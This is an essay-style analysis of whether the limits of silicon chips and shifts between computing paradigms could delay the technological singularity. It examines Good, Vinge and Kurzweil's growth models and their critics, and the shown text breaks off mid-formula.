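# Whether changes of computing hardware delay the technological singularity

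## What would it mean for hardware to delay the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives technical change too fast for humans to follow or control. The term comes from mathematics, where *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. Most people who expect a technological singularity expect computers to bring it about. Since the 1960s, computers have improved largely because engineers kept fitting more and smaller transistors onto silicon chips, but transistors cannot shrink forever. Some writers conclude that silicon will stop improving before the singularity arrives, and that switching to another technology will delay it by years. Others, following the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reply that computing has already changed technologies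 several times without interrupting its growth.

Whether hardware could delay the singularity depends first on what "singularity" means. Writers use the word for at least three different events, and hardware matters much more to some of them than to others.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest version is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster than the last. The British mathematician Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. The first ultraintelligent machine would need a big enough computer, but after that the argument does not require chips to improve at any particular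 rate, because the machine might improve its own programs. How far the loop could run on a fixed stock of chips is an open question. The obstacle Good stressed was that the designers would have to know more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, emphasized what comes after the singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and called it a point where "our old models must be discarded", so that people living before it cannot forecast life after it. He compared this change to the one that separates humans from other animals.

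Hardware has a larger role in Vinge's version of the singularity. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. He wrote that all but the biological route depend on better hardware. Based on the steady improvement of hardware, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also expected the software to need many false starts, so the hardware would probably have to become substantially more powerful than a brain before anyone succeeded.

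In 1992, it was unclear how far computers were from matching the brain. Vinge described a workshop that August at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a singularity, and hardware would instead level off early in the 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to improve it further. In that scenario, the lack of machine intelligence stops hardware progress, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

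Kurzweil's forecast depends the most on hardware. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of growth itself rises, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. He expects an AI to do everything a human can by 2029. He forecasts that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines, a line quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A billion is about thirty doublings. If intelligence rose in step with computation, which is a large assumption, they would take thirty years at one a year and sixty years at one every two years, so a slower chip industry would delay the date.

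An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, because a quantity that grows in proportion to itself, $dx/dt = kx$, is finite at every date. To reach infinity at a finite date, it must grow faster, for example in proportion to its square, $dx/dt = kx^2$, which reaches infinity at $t = 1/(kx_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting value. Good's loop would behave like the second equation if each better machine shortened the next round by enough. Kurzweil's 2045 is the date when a smooth curve reaches a certain height, so anything that flattens the curve delays that date.

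### The trends that could stop

Moore's law is the observed doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, which compounds to a factor of 32 in ten years and about 1,000 in twenty. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, was describing what manufacturers were achieving, and no law of physics guarantees that the doubling will continue. The number of transistors also doesn't measure a chip's speed.

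For decades Dennard scaling connected the two. Under this rule, from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, a transistor's power use falls in proportion to its area, so power per unit of chip area stays constant. A switching transistor uses power of roughly $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, the transistor's area halves. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4 and frequency can rise by the same factor, so the transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space and run faster, while giving off the same total heat.

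The rule failed around 2005. Voltage could not fall much further without the transistors leaking current when they were off, and at a fixed voltage the same shrink doubles the heat from each square millimetre. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead, while transistor counts kept rising. "The end of Moore's law" is therefore ambiguous, since one of the trends people call Moore's law ended two decades ago and AI progressed anyway.

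Kurzweil's argument depends on price-performance, the calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Price-performance can stall while Moore's law continues, or improve when it doesn't. If a denser chip costs proportionally more to make, transistor counts rise but price-performance stays the same. Price-performance can also double with no change in transistor size, if a manufacturer finds a way to make an old design at half the cost.

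These trends all belong to technologies with limits, which tend to follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as the limit nears. The usual formula is $x(t) = L/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_0$ the date when the technology reaches half of $L$. Long before $t_0$, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Even when a technology has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the pure exponential, a difference that ordinary scatter in the data can hide. A long run of steady doubling is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling is far away, and locating it requires looking at the physics and the cost of manufacture. Kurzweil accepts that each technology flattens but claims that another takes over. In a piece on the website Edge, he counted the integrated circuit as the fifth technology to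 carry exponential growth in computing.

### What changes in a paradigm shift

A computing paradigm, in Kurzweil's sense, is the device technology from which engineers build computers, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. People also speak of a paradigm shift when chip designers adopt a new architecture or physicists propose a new model of computation. This causes much confusion, because success at one kind of change is only weak evidence of success at the others.

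The move from vacuum tubes to transistors was a change of device. Both are electrical switches, so the same logic works on either, but the materials, the factories and the engineers' knowledge of how to make the switches reliably had to change. A better switch speeds up every kind of calculation and has its own limit on performance.

AI work moved from CPUs to GPUs without changing the basic switch, the transistor. A CPU is a general-purpose processor and a GPU performs many simple calculations at once, but manufacturers make both in CMOS, the silicon technology used in nearly all current chips. Programmers have to rewrite their software for GPUs, and only work that splits into parallel pieces gains much. If 95 percent of a program can run in parallel, a thousand processors speed it up about twentyfold, because the remaining 5 percent still runs one step at a time. AI work splits very well.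 The success of GPUs shows how much performance designers can gain by rearranging silicon circuits, but it is very weak evidence about whether the industry could replace silicon.

Quantum computing is a more fundamental change than either, because it replaces the elementary operations. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Algorithms that use this property are enormously faster on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, but they offer no general speed-up for ordinary arithmetic. A working quantum computer could therefore be used alongside silicon for decades without replacing it.

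### The argument for a delay

With the terms in place, the case for a delay comes down to four premises:

1. The singularity requires much more computing power than exists now.
2. Silicon chips will stop improving before computing reaches that level.
3. No successor to silicon will be ready in time.
4. Nothing else will make up the loss.

The argument is more fragile than it sounds because its conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent would give all four together only a 24 percent chance. The premises are not quite independent, though, because the more computing power the singularity requires, the more likely silicon is to reach its limits first.

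The first premise fits Kurzweil's version best and Good's worst. If people already own enough hardware for an ultraintelligent machine and lack only the right program, future changes in silicon will not affect when the explosion starts. Much of the popular discussion concerns the second and third premises. The physicist Michio Kaku, for example, has forecast trouble for computing as silicon reaches its limits. The fourth premise gets less attention but is the broadest. Companies can buy more chips of the same quality, designers can build accelerators (chips for the parallel arithmetic that AI uses), and researchers can find methods that get the same AI performance from less computation. Halving the computation a task needs helps that task as much as doubling chip speed.

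"Delay" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in importance. Suppose computing power doubles every two years until 2030, stops growing, and resumes in 2035 with a new technology that doubles it every year. The stall is a setback because computing falls behind the old trend, but it catches up in 2040. A threshold expected in 2036 is therefore reached in 2038, while one expected in 2045 is not delayed.

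If growth resumes only at its old rate after the five-year stall, computing never returns to its earlier trend, and every later threshold arrives five years late. The length of the delay depends on how fast the successor improves as well as on how long the stall lasts. If the successor's performance doubled every eighteen months, it would take fifteen years to catch up.

Under a permanent ceiling, hardware growth stops and does not resume. If the ceiling is below what the singularity requires, the singularity never comes through hardware. Vinge imagined such a world as having very powerful machines that nobody could improve further, and thought it would probably be a golden age and also "an end of progress". Evidence that silicon is near its limit supports at most the prediction of a setback. Predicting a lasting delay also requires evidence that silicon's successor will not make up for the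 lost growth, and predicting a permanent ceiling requires evidence that no successor will work.

### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. Kahn (2026) collected their statements in the Fortune article *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of its "foothills".

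Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July on the podcast Relentless, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The reporter defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, but Altman's quoted remarks don't mention this criterion. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described an exponential curve with no single tipping point. In a June 2025 post, he had already written that humanity was "past the event horizon" but only "close to building digital superintelligence". His singularity can evidently begin before superintelligence exists, whereas for Good and Vinge superintelligence triggers the singularity.

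The most careful statement is Clark (2026), *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, the text of an address that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He defined the singularity as a future in which AI systems speed up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans struggle to keep up, and said the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". His evidence included AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, laboratory equipment controlled by AI, and the output of Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

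Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's condition was stricter. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence", Vinge wrote, and he listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the symptoms that would come before the singularity. By that standard, Clark's examples are signs that the singularity is approaching. By Clark's own account, Good's loop had not closed either. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reported his view that full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, was more likely to become possible in 2027.

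El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk went further in a post of 22 November, declaring that superintelligence itself had arrived. If true, this would meet Vinge's criterion. The post followed an announcement by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, that he and the AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a mathematical function. Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence. Even a correct proof would show extraordinary ability in only one intellectual activity, but Good's definition requires it in all of them. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

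If the singularity did begin in 2026, it began on silicon, and later problems with chips cannot delay its start. A stall in chip progress could still slow what follows, since Clark placed much of the acceleration in the coming years. The singularity is still ahead by the definitions of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, so hardware could delay it.

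## Why did Kurzweil expect growth to pass from one computing technology to the next?

Kurzweil expected growth to pass to a new technology because it had done so before. Engineers had been making calculation cheaper since long before the first chip, and by his count they had gone through four earlier technologies. He thought people who worried about the end of Moore's law were looking at too short a stretch of history. In his 2001 essay he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that computing would keep growing afterward.

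### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil calculated how many instructions per second each of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century performed for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. His points curved upwards because growth was accelerating. The speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

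The machines belong to five computing paradigms. The oldest are electromechanical calculators, like those used for the 1890 US census. Next came relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), then vacuum tubes, and then separate transistors. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, came last and are the only paradigm that Moore's law describes.

Kurzweil also explained why each successor should arrive just as its predecessor flattened. In his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he said that research pressure grows as a technology nears its limit, because people look harder for a replacement. The transistor arrived when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum. He saw the same pattern in 2001, when researchers in dozens of projects were already working on three-dimensional circuits, his candidate for the sixth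 paradigm.

Kurzweil called the general principle the law of accelerating returns and applied it to everything from the evolution of cells to the internet. For computing, it rests on two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and as computing gets cheaper, people spend more money on improving it. A common objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil replied that technology builds on accumulated knowledge and human ingenuity, which aren't used up as the rabbits' food is. He accepted that matter and energy ultimately limit computation but didn't expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

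Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended the curve back beyond the integrated circuit before Kurzweil did. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in 1974 he had charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. In the 1980s he plotted the cost of computing for his book *Mind Children*. His later chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), covers 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, including mechanical calculators, and also curves upwards. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives doubling times of two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s.

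Kurzweil and Moravec shared data, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. Kurzweil's sources for the 2005 version of his graph, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include Moravec's computer data and book *Mind Children*.

### The equations

Kurzweil also built a mathematical model of the growth. He set it out in the essay and solved it more carefully in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. The model has two main quantities. $V$ is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a given cost, and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

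$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1c_2W$. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so

$$W = W_0e^{c_1c_2t}$$

where $W_0$ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth. Its doubling time, $\ln 2/(c_1c_2)$, never changes, so this version can't explain why the graph curves upwards.

For the second version, Kurzweil added the money that people spend on computing, $N$, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by computing power:

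$$N = c_3e^{c_4t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2NV = c_1c_2c_3e^{c_4t}\,W$$

Knowledge still grows in proportion to itself, but the growth rate rises along with spending. The solution is

$$W = W_0\exp\left[\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4t}-1\right)\right]$$

This is a double exponential, because time appears in the exponent of an exponent. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves. (The 2001 essay has a slip here. Kurzweil wrote the solution as $C_a(C_b^{C_ct})^{C_dt}$, but the two powers multiply, so the exponent grows only as $t^2$. The appendix has the correct form.)

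The constants that fit Kurzweil's data are hard to reconcile with this explanation. In the curve he fitted to the twentieth century, the growth rate itself rises by a factor of 3.4 in a hundred years. If growing spending is the cause, spending must also have risen by a factor of 3.4, or about 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2 percent annual growth, the world would have been spending almost $300 billion a year on it in 1905, when there were no electronic computers. Actual spending rose far faster, so each extra dollar must have bought much less progress than the model assumes. *The Singularity is not coming*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that the same is true of science in general, where the number of researchers grows exponentially but progress stays linear.

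Neither version has a term for a paradigm running out. The constant $c_1$ turns knowledge into computing power at the same rate forever, whereas an engineer who learns to make better vacuum tubes gains very little once tubes are near their limit. To represent one technology with a ceiling $L$, the growth equation would need an extra factor:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kV\left(1-\frac{V}{L}\right)$$

Growth then stops as $V$ approaches $L$ and restarts only when a successor technology raises $L$. Computing stalls if the successor doesn't arrive in time, a possibility Kurzweil's equations leave out. The equations assume that every transition succeeds, so they can't be evidence that the next one will.

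If a stall did happen, it would cause a lasting delay under Kurzweil's equations. In the first version, growth resumes only at its old rate, so computing never makes up the lost time. In the second version, the delay is slightly shorter because spending can keep rising during the pause. With his fitted constants, a stall from 2026 to 2031 would still leave computing about four years behind the original curve in 2045. Kurzweil claimed in the appendix that after a recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway, but nothing in his model of computing would produce such a recovery.

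Moravec had already tried several models of this kind in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In one, people add to knowledge $W$ unaided at a steady rate, and each addition multiplies computing power $V$, so that $dW/dt = 1$ and $V = e^W$. This gives $V = e^t$, an ordinary Moore's law. The first version of Kurzweil's model gives the same curve, but with computers producing all the new knowledge. The historical record of exponential growth therefore can't show whether computers were speeding up their own improvement.

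If computers produce the knowledge and each addition to it multiplies their power, then $dW/dt = e^W$, and computing power becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec got the same result from the weaker assumption that computing power grows as the square of knowledge. He thought the assumption that each addition multiplies computing power was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil more cautiously assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, $V = c_1W$, and he rejected the infinite solutions because matter and energy appear to be finite.

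### Testing the formula

Kurzweil's forecasts come from this formula, which he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,\times\,(20.40/6.00)^{(y-1900)/100}\,-\,11.00}$$

Here $y$ is the year and $S$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For 2023, 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and $3.4^{1.23}$ is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03, so $S$ is $10^{16.03}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$. The doubling times in the table come from the slope of the curve in each year.

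| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2005 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain in 2023. In 2001 he estimated that capacity at $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. In 2005 he used $10^{16}$ and kept the date, which is reasonable because his curve more than doubles in a year. He also estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would require $10^{19}$ calculations per second, a level the formula reaches in 2031. He expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of all human brains combined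 by about 2049.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. The formula predicted an increase by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the gain he reports.

The formula reached 11,200 times its own 2005 value around the beginning of 2019. Measured by growth since 2005, hardware in 2023 was therefore about four years behind the forecast.

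The book's graph of the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023 allows a rough check on the formula's absolute level. The graph's vertical scale ends at a trillion computations per second per dollar, or $10^{15}$ per $1,000, and the formula's value for 2023 is eleven times higher. The formula passed $10^{15}$ in late 2019, so the best hardware on the graph was at least three years behind it, before correcting for the different dollars used in the formula and the graph.

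Kurzweil nonetheless writes in the book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". Growth continued but stopped accelerating. A factor of 11,200 in 18 years is a doubling every 16 months on average, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. In 2001 he also stressed that the logarithmic plot was not a straight line, but in 2024 he called it "a roughly straight line". The newer graph leaves out the slow early decades because it starts in 1939, but a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot is still ordinary exponential growth.

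Without the second exponential, hardware could fall decades behind Kurzweil's forecast even if it never stalled, though the delay would be small at first. If computing matched the formula in 2005 and then doubled every 16 months, $1,000 would buy $10^{16}$ calculations per second in about 2029, six years late. It would buy $10^{26}$, the capacity of all human brains, in about 2073, some 24 years late.

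These lags depend on how one counts, and the biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as a calculation. A chip can do more operations per second if each handles fewer digits. As an illustration with round figures, an accelerator that costs $30,000 and performs $10^{16}$ operations per second on four-bit numbers would provide $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per $1,000, about 330 times less than the formula gives for 2026. The formula passed that level in 2018, so the lag would be eight years. If the same chip does a quarter as many operations on sixteen-bit numbers, counting those instead makes the lag ten years. To match the formula's 2026 value at the same price, the accelerator would need to perform $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second.

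Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Comparing his formula with ordinary processors is therefore unfair to him. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec's 2009 figure of about 10,000 million instructions per second for a home computer. If such a machine cost $1,000, it fell short of the formula by a factor of about 60, which is within the factor of 100 that Kurzweil assumed. But this assumption also means that part of his forecast came from a change in the kind of calculation and not from a trend in the old kind, and the switch to specialized chips could give that gain only once.

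Inflation matters less. In the US, $1,000 in 2000 bought as much as nearly $1,800 in 2023, so comparing the formula with 2023 prices without correcting for inflation exaggerates the lag by a little less than a year. Two other mismatches are harder to correct. Kurzweil's early machines were complete computers, whereas the price of an accelerator may exclude the server around it. Manufacturers also advertise peak speeds that real programs seldom reach.

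Even with these uncertainties, four years is a modest error over an 18-year period in which the formula predicted growth by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The result is weaker evidence about paradigm shifts, because manufacturers made nearly all their chips in silicon CMOS throughout the period, so there was no change of device to predict.

### "Until they don't"

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a critique in MIT Technology Review, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is an extrapolation from past rates of progress, not a law of physics, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They added that much of the law's exponential shape comes from assuming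 a constant supply of ever more powerful computers, which is the point in dispute.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) defended the law against Allen by comparing it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he argued that technology as a whole can likewise be predictable when single projects are not. He also said Allen had confused a paradigm with the overall trend. Engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, and as that limit came into view, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm".

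The second reply answers a naive version of the objection, that growth in computing must stop because silicon has limits. It doesn't answer Allen and Greaves, because they can argue that the succession of paradigms could also end.

The comparison with thermodynamics is less convincing. Physicists can predict how a gas behaves because the irregularities of its vast number of molecules average out, and because they can derive the result from how molecules move. Five computing paradigms give only four transitions, and a handful of laboratories and companies can decide each one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence from four cases is. If every transition has the same unknown chance of going smoothly, all values of that chance are equally likely beforehand, and the first four went smoothly, then the fifth has a 5 in 6 chance of doing so. That is decent evidence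 in Kurzweil's favour, but it leaves a 1 in 6 chance of an interruption, and it assumes that the four transitions really were smooth.

Allen and Greaves emphasised software at least as much as hardware. They argued that faster machines would not be enough, because writing the necessary programs required a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows such research because each discovery reveals further complications. Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, since it has to fit in the genome, and that much of AI had progressed without insight into how the brain works. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* judged that Allen had given too little evidence to settle whether progress would be too slow. On the need to understand cognition first, events have favoured Kurzweil. By 2024 he could point to language models that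 turn ordinary sentences into computer code, which their designers had built without a complete theory of the mind. This success doesn't support his claim about hardware, though, because if better methods can do so much, the singularity may depend less on growth in computing power than he supposed.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential. Kurzweil can't answer this just by admitting that every paradigm is an S-curve, because a series of S-curves can add up to one larger S-curve, whose early part would also look exponential. The blog post *The Singularity Is Far* grants that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really an S-curve, but disagrees with his expectation that trends will continue almost unabated up to fundamental physical limits. Its author expects human malice,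 stupidity and greed to interrupt them much earlier.

The slower growth since 2005 gives Modis little support if it was a steady slowdown from a doubling every 12 months to one every 16. A simple logistic curve stays almost exponential until the last few doublings before its ceiling, so a steady slowdown would fit it poorly. But the total of 11,200 is also consistent with yearly doubling from 2005 until the middle of 2018 and no growth after that. Kurzweil describes the graph as roughly straight, which counts against such an abrupt stop, though the first few years of a flattening would be easy to miss on a scale that covers eighteen powers of ten.

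Other critics suspect the choice of data. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was picking points that fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines makes the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculator from 1901 could compete with a computer from 2001. The choice of machines could affect how fast the early ones appear to improve, and therefore how sharply the line bends. Kurzweil's formula gives a gain of about 6,000 times between 1900 and 1940, and Moravec found about a thousandfold. The economist William Nordhaus, in *The Progress of Computing* (2002), estimated perhaps a tenfold gain in the whole century before the Second World War.

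*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses Kurzweil more broadly of cherry-picking, saying that his book omits the many technologies that have violated the law of accelerating returns. Lanier had raised one such case, transport, with Kurzweil, who conceded that it was "resting at the top of an S-curve". Kurzweil attributed this to a lack of demand, since people could increasingly meet by video or send information instead of objects.

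This concession narrows the law considerably, because it means a technology can reach its limit and stay there if customers find another way to get what they want. By this reasoning, a successor to silicon is less likely to arrive promptly if companies can get what they need from better programs or more of the existing chips. Strong demand for computing would bring more money to the search for a successor, but Kurzweil's equations don't include how long that search takes.

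## Why might a change of computing technology cause a setback?

A change of technology would cause a setback if silicon chips stopped improving before a replacement could match them. Kurzweil expected the search for a replacement to intensify as silicon neared its limit, but the replacement could still arrive late. Michio Kaku has argued from the physics of silicon that this could happen. Other writers have predicted a slowdown for different reasons, some of which have little to do with hardware.

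### Kaku's first roadblock

In *What Will Replace Silicon?* (Time, 2000), Kaku surveyed the candidates. A molecular computer would use a single molecule in place of each transistor, and a quantum dot computer would use a single electron. Nobody had a viable prototype of either, and both needed wires and insulators the size of atoms, which were very hard to mass-produce. Quantum computers could do only trivial calculations on about five atoms and would need millions of atoms for useful work. Kaku concluded that none of these designs was "ready for prime time". He wrote that slower progress might be "a small price to pay for our freedom", because Kurzweil had suggested that computers would be considerably smarter than people by 2050 if Moore's law continued.

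In *What happens when computers stop shrinking?* (Salon, 2011), an extract from his book *Physics of the Future*, Kaku forecast that Moore's law would gradually fail around 2020 or soon afterward, and that Silicon Valley might then slowly become a "rust belt" unless someone found a replacement. Manufacturers etch circuits with ultraviolet light, and Kaku calculated that its shortest wavelength, about 10 nanometres, limits them to transistors about thirty atoms across. When the thinnest layer of a chip is only about five atoms thick, quantum effects cause electrons to leak out of it and short-circuit the chip. In an interview with Leonard (2011), *Michio Kaku looks to the physics of the future*, he named heat as the other obstacle and said physicists were "desperately trying to create the post-silicon era".

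Kaku's book lists six roadblocks to the singularity, starting with the end of Moore's law. *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks* (Cannon, 2011) quotes and answers each one. Kaku expected progress to slow and perhaps stop between 2020 and 2025, and concluded that forecasts of computer speed might be unreliable after that. He didn't estimate how late this might make the singularity. Most of the other roadblocks don't involve chips. For example, Kaku doubted that software would improve exponentially, and thought scientists might need until late this century to reverse-engineer the brain.

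Lincoln Cannon, an advocate of human enhancement, replied that computing had improved exponentially for many years and that people could always find reasons for a trend to continue or stop. This doesn't answer Kaku, who had given a physical reason why transistors must stop shrinking. Cannon's better point was that even a few more decades of growth would bring "an unprecedented wild ride". Doubling every two years for thirty years multiplies computing power by about 33,000, and if computing reaches a milestone before growth hits its limit, the limit can't delay that milestone.

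Kaku's argument also has a gap. He showed that silicon must eventually stop improving and that no successor was ready in 2000, but a setback requires that no successor be ready when silicon stops improving, which he estimated would be at least twenty years later.

### A slowdown without a physical limit

Vernor Vinge thought hardware performance could level off long before it reached any physical limit. In his 1993 essay, he attributed this to a failure to automate chip design. He later said it could also happen if customers stopped wanting faster chips.

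The idea starts with a half-joking rule that Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, called "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software, $E$, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, $H$:

$$E = a\log_2 H$$

Each doubling of $H$ then adds a fixed amount, $a$, to software effectiveness. After ten doublings, the next one makes software 10 percent more effective, compared with only 2 percent after fifty.

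*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a possible future in which the singularity still hasn't happened by 2040. Ambitious software projects fail so badly that nobody can make proper use of better chips. Demand for better chips falls, and manufacturers slow down their plans for improving them. Research on new materials eventually stagnates too, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest.

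Vinge presented this as a scenario worth planning for, but he still thought the singularity was the most likely future that didn't involve a catastrophe. He also shared much of Kurzweil's view of hardware. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the overall improvement of hardware as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies.

Even so, his scenario exposes a weakness in Kurzweil's claim that research pressure grows as a technology nears its limit. Chip companies pay for much of their research out of sales. Kaku asked why anyone would buy a new computer that was no faster than the old one. If few people did, companies would have less money to find a successor just when they needed one. This matters less if customers want far more computing than they have, because they will keep buying chips that are no better than their old ones. As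 long as AI developers can turn extra computing into better systems, Vinge's fall in demand is unlikely.

Theodore Modis made the most specific prediction of a pause in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that growth usually comes in a series of S-curves, separated by lulls about as long as the bursts of growth. He expected a lull of about 20 years in microchips and PC operating systems, with new S-curves starting slowly from around 2030. If chips stopped improving for 20 years instead of doubling every two, they would end up about a thousand times below the old trend.

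Modis's evidence for this was weak. Part of it was the time between new versions of Microsoft Windows. Windows Vista had lasted 57 percent as long as Windows XP, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53 percent as long. He inferred from these shortening intervals that Windows would be between 69 and 80 percent of the way to its limit by 2012. But the timing of a new version depends on the company's plans as well as on how much the technology can still improve.

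Kurzweil replied to Modis that the number of transistors on a chip measures only one paradigm, whereas price-performance covers all of them and had not slowed. Later data support Kurzweil on this point. The lull Modis expected should have begun around 2010, but by Kurzweil's 2024 figures, price-performance doubled every 16 months on average between 2005 and 2023.

### The slowdown hypothesis

*The slowdown hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti, 2011) is an abstract about research on the mind, although its title suggests another argument about computers. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, of the University of Messina, expanded it into a 2012 book chapter. They accepted that people might build intelligent machines but doubted that progress would accelerate, because each discovery about intelligence reveals more for scientists to explain.

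They defined the distance between a machine and a human as

$$D = \sum_{p \in P}(1-b_p)$$

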